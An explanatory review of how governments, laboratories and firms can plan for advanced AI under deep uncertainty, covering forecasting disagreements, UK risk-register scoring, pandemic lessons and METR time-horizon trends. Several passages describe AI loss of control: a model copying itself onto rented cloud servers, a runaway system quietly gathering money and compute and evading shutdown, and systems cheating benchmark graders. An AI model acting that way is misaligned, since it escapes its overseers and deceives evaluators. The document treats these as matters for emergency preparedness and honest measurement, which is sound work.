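# Planning for advanced AI under deep uncertainty

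## What makes advanced AI so hard to plan for?

Advanced AI means general-purpose artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at a wide range of work. Governments, AI laboratories, research funders and firms already make decisions that depend on when such systems will arrive and what will follow, such as how many inspectors to train, which safeguards to build, and whether to sign a fifteen-year office lease for a thousand clerks. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no single definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models did most of the work on this review for the American research organisation RAND, and human researchers checked and revised the drafts, so it is more useful as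 a summary of the debate than as independent evidence.

Advanced AI is hard to plan for partly because experts disagree widely about when it will arrive. Early in 2026 some laboratory leaders expected AGI within one to four years, while the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers put a similar milestone in 2047. A planner who chooses a date halfway between these forecasts lands in the late 2030s, roughly a decade too late if the laboratory leaders are right and a decade too early if the survey is. Ordinary planning works well when probabilities can be measured but badly when, as here, they can't, a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921.

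### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group because the situation is too nearly unique.

Fire insurance shows how risk works. Nobody can tell whether a particular house will burn, but an insurer can predict roughly how many will. Suppose it covers 10,000 houses, of which one in 500 burns in an average year. It can expect about 20 fires a year, and if the fires are independent, the count will fall between roughly 11 and 29 in 19 years out of 20. Each owner pays for the average loss plus a margin, which turns a hazard that could ruin one household into a steady cost. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* gives the example of champagne makers, who lose a nearly constant share of bottles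 to bursting and add the loss to the price.

Knight's example of uncertainty is a manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging a factory. The manufacturer can measure some of the relevant factors and will end up with an estimate, perhaps even with a degree of confidence in it, but has no record of sufficiently similar factory extensions to check it against. Advanced AI is a more extreme case of the same problem. No earlier economy has gone through the arrival of machines that do most skilled work, and there is no group of such economies across which to spread a loss.

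Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. Anyone who interprets similarity loosely enough can group cases into a class, and he saw every gradation between a well-sorted group of fire hazards and a wholly unique judgement. He also conceded that the distinction makes no practical difference to a person facing one isolated decision, who acts on a best estimate as if it were a set of odds.

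Planning for advanced AI becomes hard when a ministry, a laboratory and a legislature have to act together but assign different probabilities to what might happen, with no track record to show whose numbers deserve more weight. A single planner can still follow orthodox decision theory. As Helgeson (2018) describes it in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, the theory requires the planner to give each possible state of the world a probability and each consequence a value, then choose the act with the highest average value. Because a planner has to act on some estimate anyway, this method raises a serious objection to treating deep uncertainty as a separate subject, but it doesn't settle whose probabilities a group should use.

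### Deep uncertainty

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces in a system interact, how probable different values of its key variables are, or how to value the possible outcomes. Knight's distinction concerns probabilities, and this newer definition adds disputes about how the world works and what people should want. AI planners face all three problems at once.

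The sharpest dispute over how to model AI progress concerns scaling. Researchers have found that a language model's prediction error falls along a regular curve, a power law, as developers add computing power. If the error is proportional to C^(−b), where C is computing power and b is a small positive constant, then each doubling of C multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is among those who expect larger versions of current systems, which increasingly help to build their successors, to reach AGI soon. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that systems which generate text word by word lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan, and that reaching human-level AI will take a different design. Both sides can accept the curve but disagree about whether lower error leads to general competence, so another data point on the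 curve will not settle the dispute. Which view a planner adopts determines what to watch. Orders for chips and data centres give early warning if Amodei is right, but may reflect little more than how much money investors have committed if LeCun is right.

Disagreement over probabilities persists even after long discussion. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of forecasting short-range questions. Sarma and colleagues report that after months of structured argument, the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI.

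Planners who agree on everything else can still disagree because their values differ. Suppose a laboratory has a model that speeds up software work but also helps attackers break into networks. An investor and a security official both accept a 5 per cent chance that an open release leads to a serious attack and a 95 per cent chance that it brings only benefits, which they both value at 1 unit. The investor counts the attack as a loss of 10 units, so release has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, and the investor favours it. The official counts the attack as a loss of 40 units, gets 0.95 − 2 = −1.05, and opposes release. The expected value becomes negative once the loss exceeds 19 units. Better forecasting would not resolve their disagreement, because they already share the same forecast.

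### Capability, deployment and societal change

Some of the disagreement over when advanced AI will arrive is shallower than it looks, because people use one word for events that may be decades apart. Sarma and colleagues distinguish capability, deployment and societal change. A capability exists as soon as any system has it, probably inside the company that built the system and possibly before any test can confirm it. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products and workflows. Societal change begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

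Forecasts about advanced AI can give different dates because they predict different events. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 can both be correct. A labour ministry that relied on the researcher's forecast might set up a retraining programme for office workers, with most of its places in 2029 and 2030. Even if a laboratory had AGI in 2030, hospitals, insurers and courts would still need approvals, liability rules and new procedures before they could rely on it, and the first large effect on employment might not appear until 2045. The ministry would then have spent its budget fifteen years early, moving people out of jobs that still existed and into jobs that planners had to guess at. A cyber-security agency that planned around the economist's date would prepare too late, because attackers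 with access to a capable system can use it before the economy has changed.

Planners can depend on the events being separate, but any particular number of years between them is a guess. When American manufacturers took up electricity, two to four decades passed between the first adoption and productivity gains across the sector. There are good reasons to doubt that AI will take as long. Developers can distribute software through the cloud almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help its users overcome the obstacles to adopting it. Sceptics reply that the number of users is the wrong measure, since deep integration needs regulation, reorganisation and often physical machinery. They can point to a Danish study that found minimal effects on the labour market, but its data end in early 2024, before most of the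 systems now in use were released, so it is weak evidence of how fast more capable ones will spread.

### What planners do not have

Advanced AI has not arrived by the demanding definitions that most surveys use. Some older forecasts named dates that have since passed, and those forecasts failed, but Sarma and colleagues note that most were informal and had vague targets. Most of the forecasts that planners now consult name dates still ahead, so nobody can score them yet. If a weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on a hundred different days, anyone can check whether it rained on about thirty of them, but nobody can run that check on a single event that is still in the future. Forecasters can build up a record on short, well-specified questions, such as whether a model will pass 90 per cent on a named test by a given date, but skill at those may not carry over to predicting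 the arrival of AGI.

Measurements of AI progress also cover a short period. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks they can complete, but its data begin with models from 2019. Records of the computing power that developers use in training go back further, but they don't measure what the resulting systems can do. Tests of ability become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, an examination in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, close to the human expert level of around 90 per cent. After that, the leading models' scores were so close that the test was of little use for ranking them.

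Most planners also lack access to much of the best evidence. Few facts would matter more to them than how much AI already speeds up the development of better AI. The laboratories could work this out from their proprietary productivity figures, code logs and research records. Outsiders mostly have self-reports from laboratory staff, and Sarma and colleagues note that the staff have incentives to play up AI's contribution.

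Planners for advanced AI lack the kind of historical record that flood planners use. An engineer designing a river wall may have many decades of gauge readings, covering many floods, and can use them to estimate the height that the water exceeds once a century on average. A changing climate makes such records less reliable, but the engineer still has a record to correct. Predictions about AI can also affect what they predict, whereas a flood forecast doesn't change how high the river rises. They attract money and talent and can prompt regulation, and each of these may change when advanced AI arrives. Moore's Law, for example, started as an observation about the pace of progress in chips and became a target that firms felt they had to meet, and Gordon Moore himself came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

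### Predict-then-act planning

Most formal planning follows what Lempert and Miro, in *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, call "predict-then-act": planners estimate future conditions, then choose the best response. This works well when uncertainties are small. It works less well for advanced AI because planners have no agreed estimate to start from, and a plan that suits one arrival date may fail badly at another. Rival forecasts can contribute to gridlock, as Lempert warns, and a precise-looking figure can lead planners to overlook possible surprises.

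Planners can instead begin with the decision. Helgeson describes a stylised study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The analysts took the existing system and a single requirement, a 95 per cent chance of fully meeting demand in any given year, and worked backwards to the combinations of rainfall and temperature at which the reservoirs would fall short. That left two states of the world, too dry and wet enough. Climate scientists had to judge only the chances of those two states, rather than produce the detailed regional forecast that the usual approach would have required. The simplification loses some detail, since "too dry" covers both mild and severe shortages. A bank could plan for AI in the same way, by first finding the level of machine skill at which its fraud checks stop working and then asking how near that level is. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and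 Bankes make the approach general by replacing the question of what the long-term future will bring with the question of how to choose actions today that serve long-term interests.

Planners facing deep uncertainty use scenarios, robust strategies, and signposts. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which they use to test a plan, not to predict what will happen. A robust strategy does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may not be the best choice in any of them. A signpost is an observable fact that bears on one of the plan's assumptions, such as the share of AI research done by AI systems.

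Planners still need forecasts to judge which futures are plausible. Sarma and colleagues rate the growth in computing power and the general shift towards earlier dates as robust signals, and any specific year as a weak one. These ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, which is a lower standard than a record of correct predictions.

### The planners

A forecast is only one input to a decision, and the others depend heavily on who is deciding. Suppose a planner accepts a 20 per cent chance that, within two years, AI systems will complete several-week software projects without help.

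A government has the widest choice of responses. It can legislate, set standards, fund research, train inspectors or add the danger to a national risk register. But it acts slowly, because budgets and laws take time and few officials have the technical knowledge to judge a laboratory's claims. Because the whole population would bear the harm, a 20 per cent chance is ample reason for a government to prepare, much as defence ministries plan for wars they consider unlikely.

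A laboratory can partly control the 20 per cent. It sees the evidence first, and it can delay a release, restrict access or move staff from capabilities to safeguards. Competition is its tightest constraint. A laboratory whose leaders believe that coming second would be catastrophic will accept dangers they might refuse if they had no rivals.

Research funders, public or philanthropic, can back several projects based on incompatible views of the future and can tolerate most of them failing. But they cannot compel anyone, and a grant that takes four years to produce a result won't help with something that arrives in two.

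An ordinary firm, such as a regional insurer, can do almost nothing to change the 20 per cent. It can choose what software to buy, whom to hire and how long to commit. It can often wait to see how the technology affects other firms, which a government worried about security cannot safely do. But a single bad commitment may bankrupt the firm, so it may reasonably pay extra for a shorter lease even if it thinks the disruption is unlikely.

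## How do organisations plan for advanced AI today?

Governments' standard tool for planning for dangers that may never happen is a national risk register, which ranks possible emergencies by likelihood and harm to help officials decide what to prepare for. The UK's register is a useful example because the government publishes its scoring method and because COVID-19 tested it on a danger that officials had ranked at the top. AI fits the register poorly. The UK treats it mainly as a slow pressure that makes other emergencies worse, and much of the planning for a sudden crisis that starts with an AI system still consists of proposals and exercises.

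### How the UK scores a risk

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, the responsible government department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Independently chaired panels of specialists then challenge the department's work.

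The department gives the scenario two scores from 1 to 5. The impact score runs from minor to catastrophic and reflects the most severe consequences across seven kinds of harm, including those to people, the economy and the environment. The likelihood score depends on the chance that the event happens within a fixed period. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) uses a period of two years for malicious acts, because such threats change quickly, and five years for everything else. The first two columns below give the government's bands, and the other two convert them into yearly chances, assuming the chance is the same every year.

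| Score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance, non-malicious (five years) | Yearly chance, malicious (two years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | below 0.04% | below 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13% |
| 5 | above 25% | above 5.6% | above 13% |

A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, based on a scenario in which up to half the population falls ill. A cyber attack with the same likelihood score would be roughly two and a half times as likely in a given year.

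The wide bands help when evidence is poor, but disagreements about AI can span several of them. Three specialists might put the five-year chance of a serious loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system operates outside its developers' control, at 0.1, 3 and 20 per cent. Their scores would be 1, 3 and 4. A department that used the middle estimate would enter a 3, and one that used the average, 7.7 per cent, would enter a 4.

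The fixed period also leaves out dangers that begin after it ends. Suppose such an incident is impossible before January 2032, because no system is capable enough, and has a 10 per cent chance each year from then on. The 2026 register covers the period to mid-2031, so the incident gets the lowest score. A register published in mid-2028 would run to mid-2033 and include eighteen months of danger. The chance of an incident in those months is 1 − 0.9^1.5, or about 15 per cent, which scores 4. The score would rise three bands in two years even if nobody had learned anything new. If a government needed five years to train inspectors and waited for the higher score before starting, they would be ready in mid-2033, a year and a half after the danger began.

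### Does the register leave advanced AI out?

Critics of the register make the stronger claim that its rules exclude advanced AI altogether. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the classified assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000.

The two-year horizon is out of date as a general description, since the UK government now applies it only to malicious risks. In a House of Lords debate in January 2023, however, a member of the committee that had examined the system said that planners had "rarely been thinking beyond a two-year timeframe" (*Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2023). *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quoted a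 similar criticism. The minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, told the same debate that the main focus was on the next five years. That is still short for a technology that experts expect to arrive anywhere from the late 2020s to the middle of the century.

The likelihood floor is harder to check because the full assessment is secret. The lowest band in the public guide, below 0.2 per cent, has no stated lower limit. A chance of 1 in 100,000 a year is 0.005 per cent over five years, one-fortieth of that band's upper limit. If the floor exists, it probably matters less for AI than the horizon. Mengesha and colleagues themselves note that some forecasts now put the risks from advanced AI well above the floor.

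Their third claim, that the UK classes AI as a chronic risk, is correct. The government distinguishes acute risks, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, from chronic risks, such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance, which weaken security or prosperity over many years. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) assesses 26 chronic risks separately from the acute ones.

AI still affects the acute entries. Departments must show how chronic risks would worsen the emergencies they are responsible for, and the guide notes that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The 2026 edition also adds entries for digital failures and for disruption to data infrastructure. This approach works reasonably well when AI helps a human attacker, but less well when the AI system itself causes the incident, because officials would first have to decide whether an incident that no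 human intended counts as malicious. That decision determines whether they look two years ahead or five.

Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said in a written answer in February 2026 that the technology department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios (*Artificial Intelligence*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). The difficulty is turning a scenario in one department's register into an emergency plan that several departments can carry out.

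### The wrong pandemic

The UK's experience with COVID-19 is a reason to doubt that a higher place on the register would solve the problem. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped the register from 2008 to 2020. The government had therefore given the highest priority to roughly the right kind of emergency, but it had the wrong scenario.

Lord Arbuthnot chaired the House of Lords committee that produced *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). In a 2023 debate, he recalled an official's assurance that governments around the world saw the British assessment as a gold standard (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The committee had also heard that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time he spoke, about 211,000 people had died. The public inquiry into the pandemic put the figure in the government's non-influenza scenario at around 200 deaths, according to The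 Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*. Either figure was too low by a factor of at least a thousand.

Planners modelled a non-influenza outbreak on SARS, so they expected a disease that would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic. The inquiry called the choice of SARS "a significant error". Planners took only an influenza pandemic seriously as a result, and the influenza plans did not anticipate how readily people without symptoms would pass on COVID-19. The inquiry also found that risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 had repeatedly mentioned contingency plans for a SARS-like outbreak, but the government could not produce evidence of those plans when asked. The chair, Baroness Hallett, was not satisfied that they had ever existed.

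Hallett concluded in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024) that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She found "fatal strategic flaws" in how the government had assessed risk, and described the institutions responsible for emergency planning as labyrinthine. She also said that many people were already in poor health and that hospitals and care services normally ran close to or beyond capacity, problems that no scenario would have fixed. The Inquiry called for a much simpler system and for risk assessments that cover a wider range of possible events in its *Report and Recommendations In Brief*.

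A government could repeat the mistake with AI even if it ranked AI first among its risks. It might hire detectives and negotiators to deal with criminals who use AI to break into networks. They would have no one to arrest or negotiate with if the next crisis came from a developer's own system running on rented computers.

The UK has changed some of its methods since the pandemic. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on a plan from the previous year, states that pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. Officials are also reviewing whether the national assessment should use several scenarios for each risk, and they intend to apply the results starting in 2027. Several scenarios would help only if they call for different responses, since three influenza outbreaks of different sizes would have left the same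 gap.

### Testing the response

The other approach is to focus less on which emergency will happen and more on how the government could respond. The UK does some of this through its National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of 23 response capabilities. Officials start from the reasonable worst-case scenarios, work out the demands those would place on the state, and judge whether it could meet them. Officials need to know how likely a nationwide telecoms failure is to rate it for the register, but to assess capability they need to know how emergency services would communicate without the networks and how long they could manage.

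In 2026 the government set up its first team to "red-team" the assessment, or deliberately search for its weaknesses. The Cabinet Office says it is acting on the "systemic findings" but does not say what they were, so outsiders know that the government ran a tougher test but not how well it did. A separate programme will put plans for the largest emergencies before independent experts. The government set up this programme in response to the Covid inquiry, according to a written answer by Jarvis (*UK Resilience Academy*, Parallel Parliament, 2026), and piloted it in December 2025.

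Exercises test plans more directly. The government ran its largest pandemic exercise, Pegasus, over three main days with national departments, the devolved governments and local emergency planners, and aims to publish a report on it in winter 2026. Local tests matter because central plans can rest on bad figures. Angela Eagle, the security minister, described one case to the National Resilience Committee in July 2026 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). She said that during COVID-19 central government had advised her area, the Wirral, that 8,000 or 9,000 people would need to shield at home, but the real number was three or four times as high. Neither she nor the official who appeared with her had yet had the chance to correct the transcript.

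Mengesha and colleagues argue that the capabilities assessment is the only working way for the UK to prepare for an acute AI crisis, because the risk register treats AI as a chronic risk. This may be too optimistic, because if the planning scenarios contain no AI crisis, officials will test the country's readiness for one only where it resembles a crisis that the scenarios do include.

Plans for other emergencies could cover much of what an AI emergency would require. A hospital whose computers fail needs paper records and spare staff whatever the cause, and the government deliberately prepares for the consequences that many emergencies share. But flood and pandemic plans do not give anyone the power to make a cloud company shut down a customer's machines, or provide staff who can work out what an unfamiliar AI system is doing. In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues tentatively judged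 that a government could improvise only one of thirteen such capabilities during a crisis.

An organisation that tests its capabilities still needs to choose its scenarios well. In the 2000s the US Department of Homeland Security drew up a national list of capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues point out that this tilted the list towards terrorism, and that the scenarios kept shaping it long after the threats had changed.

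### Who would take charge?

In the UK, the department that normally deals with a subject also leads the response when something goes wrong with it. After COVID-19, the government gave the Cabinet Office shared responsibility for the largest emergencies, those that spread across sectors. Eagle defended this arrangement against proposals for a separate emergency agency, which she said would have to prepare for every kind of emergency without specialist knowledge. Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Cabinet Office's civil contingencies work, added that if resilience had its own structure, people elsewhere in government would stop treating it as part of their jobs.

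Their case is strong for floods or animal disease, where one department has the expertise and knows the people involved, but weaker for AI. The technology department holds the AI risk register, the National Cyber Security Centre handles attacks on networks, the AI Security Institute tests models, and the companies that built the systems know the most about them. Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments.

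Officials can expose gaps in their plans by working through a scenario in which an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it would have to consult, and what law would let it order the cloud provider to cut the model off. They can answer these questions without agreeing on how likely the event is. If two departments both expect to lead, or each expects the other to, they can settle the matter with little more than a few meetings.

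Mengesha and colleagues' first recommendation is to name a lead institution in advance for each kind of AI crisis and to check that it has working contacts in the AI laboratories, their suppliers and allied regulators. They cite research by the think tank Chatham House, which found that officials built the networks they relied on in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19 while those crises were already under way.

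### Plans for losing control

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, says that the literature on loss of control deals almost exclusively with prevention and alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), rather than with how to respond. He divides catastrophic incidents into those where people could regain control only by accepting extreme losses and those where they could not regain it at all. Because no emergency response can restore control in the second group, any protection must already be in place, and he recommends immediate spending to limit what a runaway system could attack.

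Some work on emergency response also recommends prevention. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), recommends that governments help protect model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) and that developers build stronger safety cultures. These steps are sensible but would mostly help before an incident. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, examined the country's readiness for AI security incidents. According to the summary of its report in Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the risk of major incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure, is growing as AI becomes more powerful and more widely used. Mengesha and colleagues object that the Centre's work and RAND's each treat one kind of crisis in depth and leave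 out the rest.

Planners must also decide when an emergency has begun. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, in line with the top tier of China's disaster plan and with California's AI safety law, Senate Bill 53. This threshold is workable for defining what a plan should prevent, but it is a poor trigger for the response, because a system that has escaped its developers' control may do no visible damage while it gathers money and computing power. By the time losses reach billions of dollars, the easiest chances to stop it may have passed.

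Exercises suggest that responders would have to improvise. In June 2024, American officials held the first federal simulation of an attack on an AI system, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, with OpenAI and Nvidia also taking part. Participants told the news outlet Axios that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). At a later crisis game, in which teams stood in for the CIA, the State Department and foreign powers, one attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for the contingencies they faced, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*. His remark is one participant's view from one game, which is much weaker evidence than an audit of agencies' plans.

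### Laboratories and other firms

Laboratories would probably see the first signs of trouble, and they have started to prepare for it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes companies already building ways to stop dangerous systems in an emergency, but it also reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A developer can switch off computers it controls but has much less power over a copy of the system running on someone else's.

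Many laboratories have also promised to take specific precautions when their models reach certain levels of danger. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these promises bind only the company that makes them, and that a firm with shareholders and rivals will struggle to bear heavy costs alone. Governments have begun to require reports of serious incidents, under California's law since January 2026 and a similar New York law from January 2027. Those laws depend on whoever receives the reports being able to work out what happened, contain it and repair the damage. An agency without those abilities would learn about a crisis sooner but could do little about it.

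Most firms use AI rather than build it, and the British government mainly offers them advice. Eagle told the committee that officials give small businesses guidance on protecting themselves, share information about risks with large companies, and regulate only the operators of critical infrastructure. The National Cyber Security Centre handled 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in the latest year, more than double the previous year's total. Hargreaves said many businesses still neglect basic measures such as software updates and access controls. But since the attacks on Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer, he said, he has received a steady stream of invitations to speak to businesses. Firms, like many governments, seem to prepare for a danger after seeing it harm others.

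Banks and insurers face stricter rules. Lord Oates, a member of the committee, noted that financial firms have to run stress tests for risks specific to their business, which the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, then evaluates. He asked whether the government could draw on that practice for cyber risks in other industries. Eagle replied that there were always lessons to learn, but for now the government preferred a voluntary approach. Under that approach, the public still bears part of the cost of a failure because, as another member, Baroness Paul, pointed out, taxpayers may have to support a large company that an attack has shut down.

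Without waiting for a regulator, a firm can test how it would cope with losing an AI service. Suppose an insurer receives 2,000 claims a day and can process 2,200 with an AI service. A security incident then forces the supplier to withdraw the service for ten working days, and staff can handle only 500 claims a day by hand. The backlog grows by 1,500 a day to 15,000. Once the service returns, the insurer has spare capacity for 200 claims a day, so it needs 75 working days to catch up. If it trains enough staff to process 1,000 claims a day by hand, the backlog peaks at 10,000 and takes 50 working days to clear. Managers can compare the price of that training with the cost of 25 more days of late payments, even without a good estimate of how likely the outage is.

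## What can short trends and loose precedents tell a planner?

An insurer can rehearse the loss of an AI service without knowing how fast AI is improving, but it needs some idea of the pace before it decides how many clerks to hire over the next five years. Because there is no long record, planners either extend the short series of measurements that exists or look at how long comparable things took in the past. Both methods produce definite-looking numbers that depend on debatable choices, and some of those choices matter far more than others.

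### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known series is METR's record of time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases the measure on 170 tasks, most of them in software. The easiest, such as telling which of four file names belongs to a given type of file, take a person a few seconds. One of the harder ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours, and the longest take about 30.

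METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. AI systems then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. For each system, the researchers fitted the curve

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50 per cent. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter than at 50 per cent. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and a system with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks, 36 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of five-hour tasks.

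The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and draw a straight line through the points. A straight line on that scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. From 2019 to early 2025, it doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 166 to 240.

The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long an AI system can work alone, as people often assume. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The human times also come from people who are new to the work. When METR tested a few repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that gap held for long tasks, a task that takes a contractor a working month of 167 hours would take an insider between 9 and 33 hours.

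### From twelve hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, about a month of work, as a milestone partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings. The table shows how long that would take at four doubling times, all from METR's data.

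| Period and tasks used for the fit | Doubling time | Months from February 2026 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days | 26 | April 2028 |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 21 | October 2027 |
| Since 2023, enlarged task set | 131 days | 16 | June 2027 |
| Since 2024, enlarged task set | 89 days | 11 | January 2027 |

The two middle rows cover the same period and mostly the same AI systems. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, removing some faulty ones and adding harder ones. The new tasks cut the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. Lowering the early values and raising the later ones made the line steeper, so the date moved four months earlier even though no system had changed. METR thinks the new set is better but measures a slightly different mix of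 difficulty.

The choice between the last two rows depends on whether something changed in 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, accepts that progress sped up but expects it to slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding successful attempts, will by then take up too large a share of spending on computing power for developers to keep multiplying it quickly. A planner who finds this persuasive has reason to prefer a longer window, while one who thinks the new training methods have further to go has reason to use the recent one. The fit since 2024 is based on few systems, and METR gives no confidence range for it.

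The 12-hour starting value and the doubling times in the table don't quite match either, because only the starting value includes a correction that METR (2026) made in March 2026. The correction fixed a mistake in regularisation, a setting that pulls fitted curves towards moderate values, and lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20 per cent and older ones' by less. The effect on the doubling times is probably small. Over 20 months, a doubling time of 89 days gives 6.8 doublings. Cutting a fifth from the final value removes about a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to roughly 93 days.

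The original trend can now be roughly tested. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. A planner who applied the 207-day rate would have expected about five hours by February 2026, less than half of what METR found. The tasks had changed in the meantime, so the comparison is imperfect, but the error is large. Kwa and colleagues had put the central date for a one-month horizon in mid-2029, with an 80 per cent range about two years wide, and every row of the table falls before that range.

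They had warned that the range left out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which they thought accounted for most of the uncertainty. Later projections have the same limitation. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend lines and produces bands by resampling the AI systems 10,000 times. The bands show how the results would vary with a different selection of systems, but leave out uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. The paper describes its dates as extrapolations that hold only if the trend continues.

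### Where the measurements run out

METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest systems. In January 2026 its set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had to estimate how long 26 of them take a human. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence range of 170 to 729. Errors of this kind tend to push all the estimates in the same direction, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises every system's estimate. The slope of the trend line is therefore more reliable than any one point on it.

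With so few long tasks, the result also depends on how METR treats cheating. A system may find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. METR searches for such cases with software and by hand, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Suppose a system makes six attempts at each of 31 tasks that take a person 12 hours. If it passes 93 of the 186 attempts, its horizon is 12 hours. If reviewers then decide that 20 of those passes were cheats, its success rate drops from 50 to 39 per cent and its horizon, on the curve described earlier, to about seven hours.

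Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Once saturated, a benchmark such as MMLU can no longer separate the best systems. Time horizons were meant to avoid this by putting tasks of very different lengths on one scale, but the scale extends only as far as the longest tasks. Since 8 May 2026, METR has warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable. It added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart that day and has added no newer system since. The best public measure of how fast AI is improving therefore becomes unreliable less than half a doubling past the 12-hour mark, and more than three doublings short of a working month.

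Statisticians have also questioned whether equal multiples of the horizon represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and used the pattern of passes and failures to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans needed, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes was thus much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they rated systems by ability, without converting it into human time, the results followed METR's line almost exactly.

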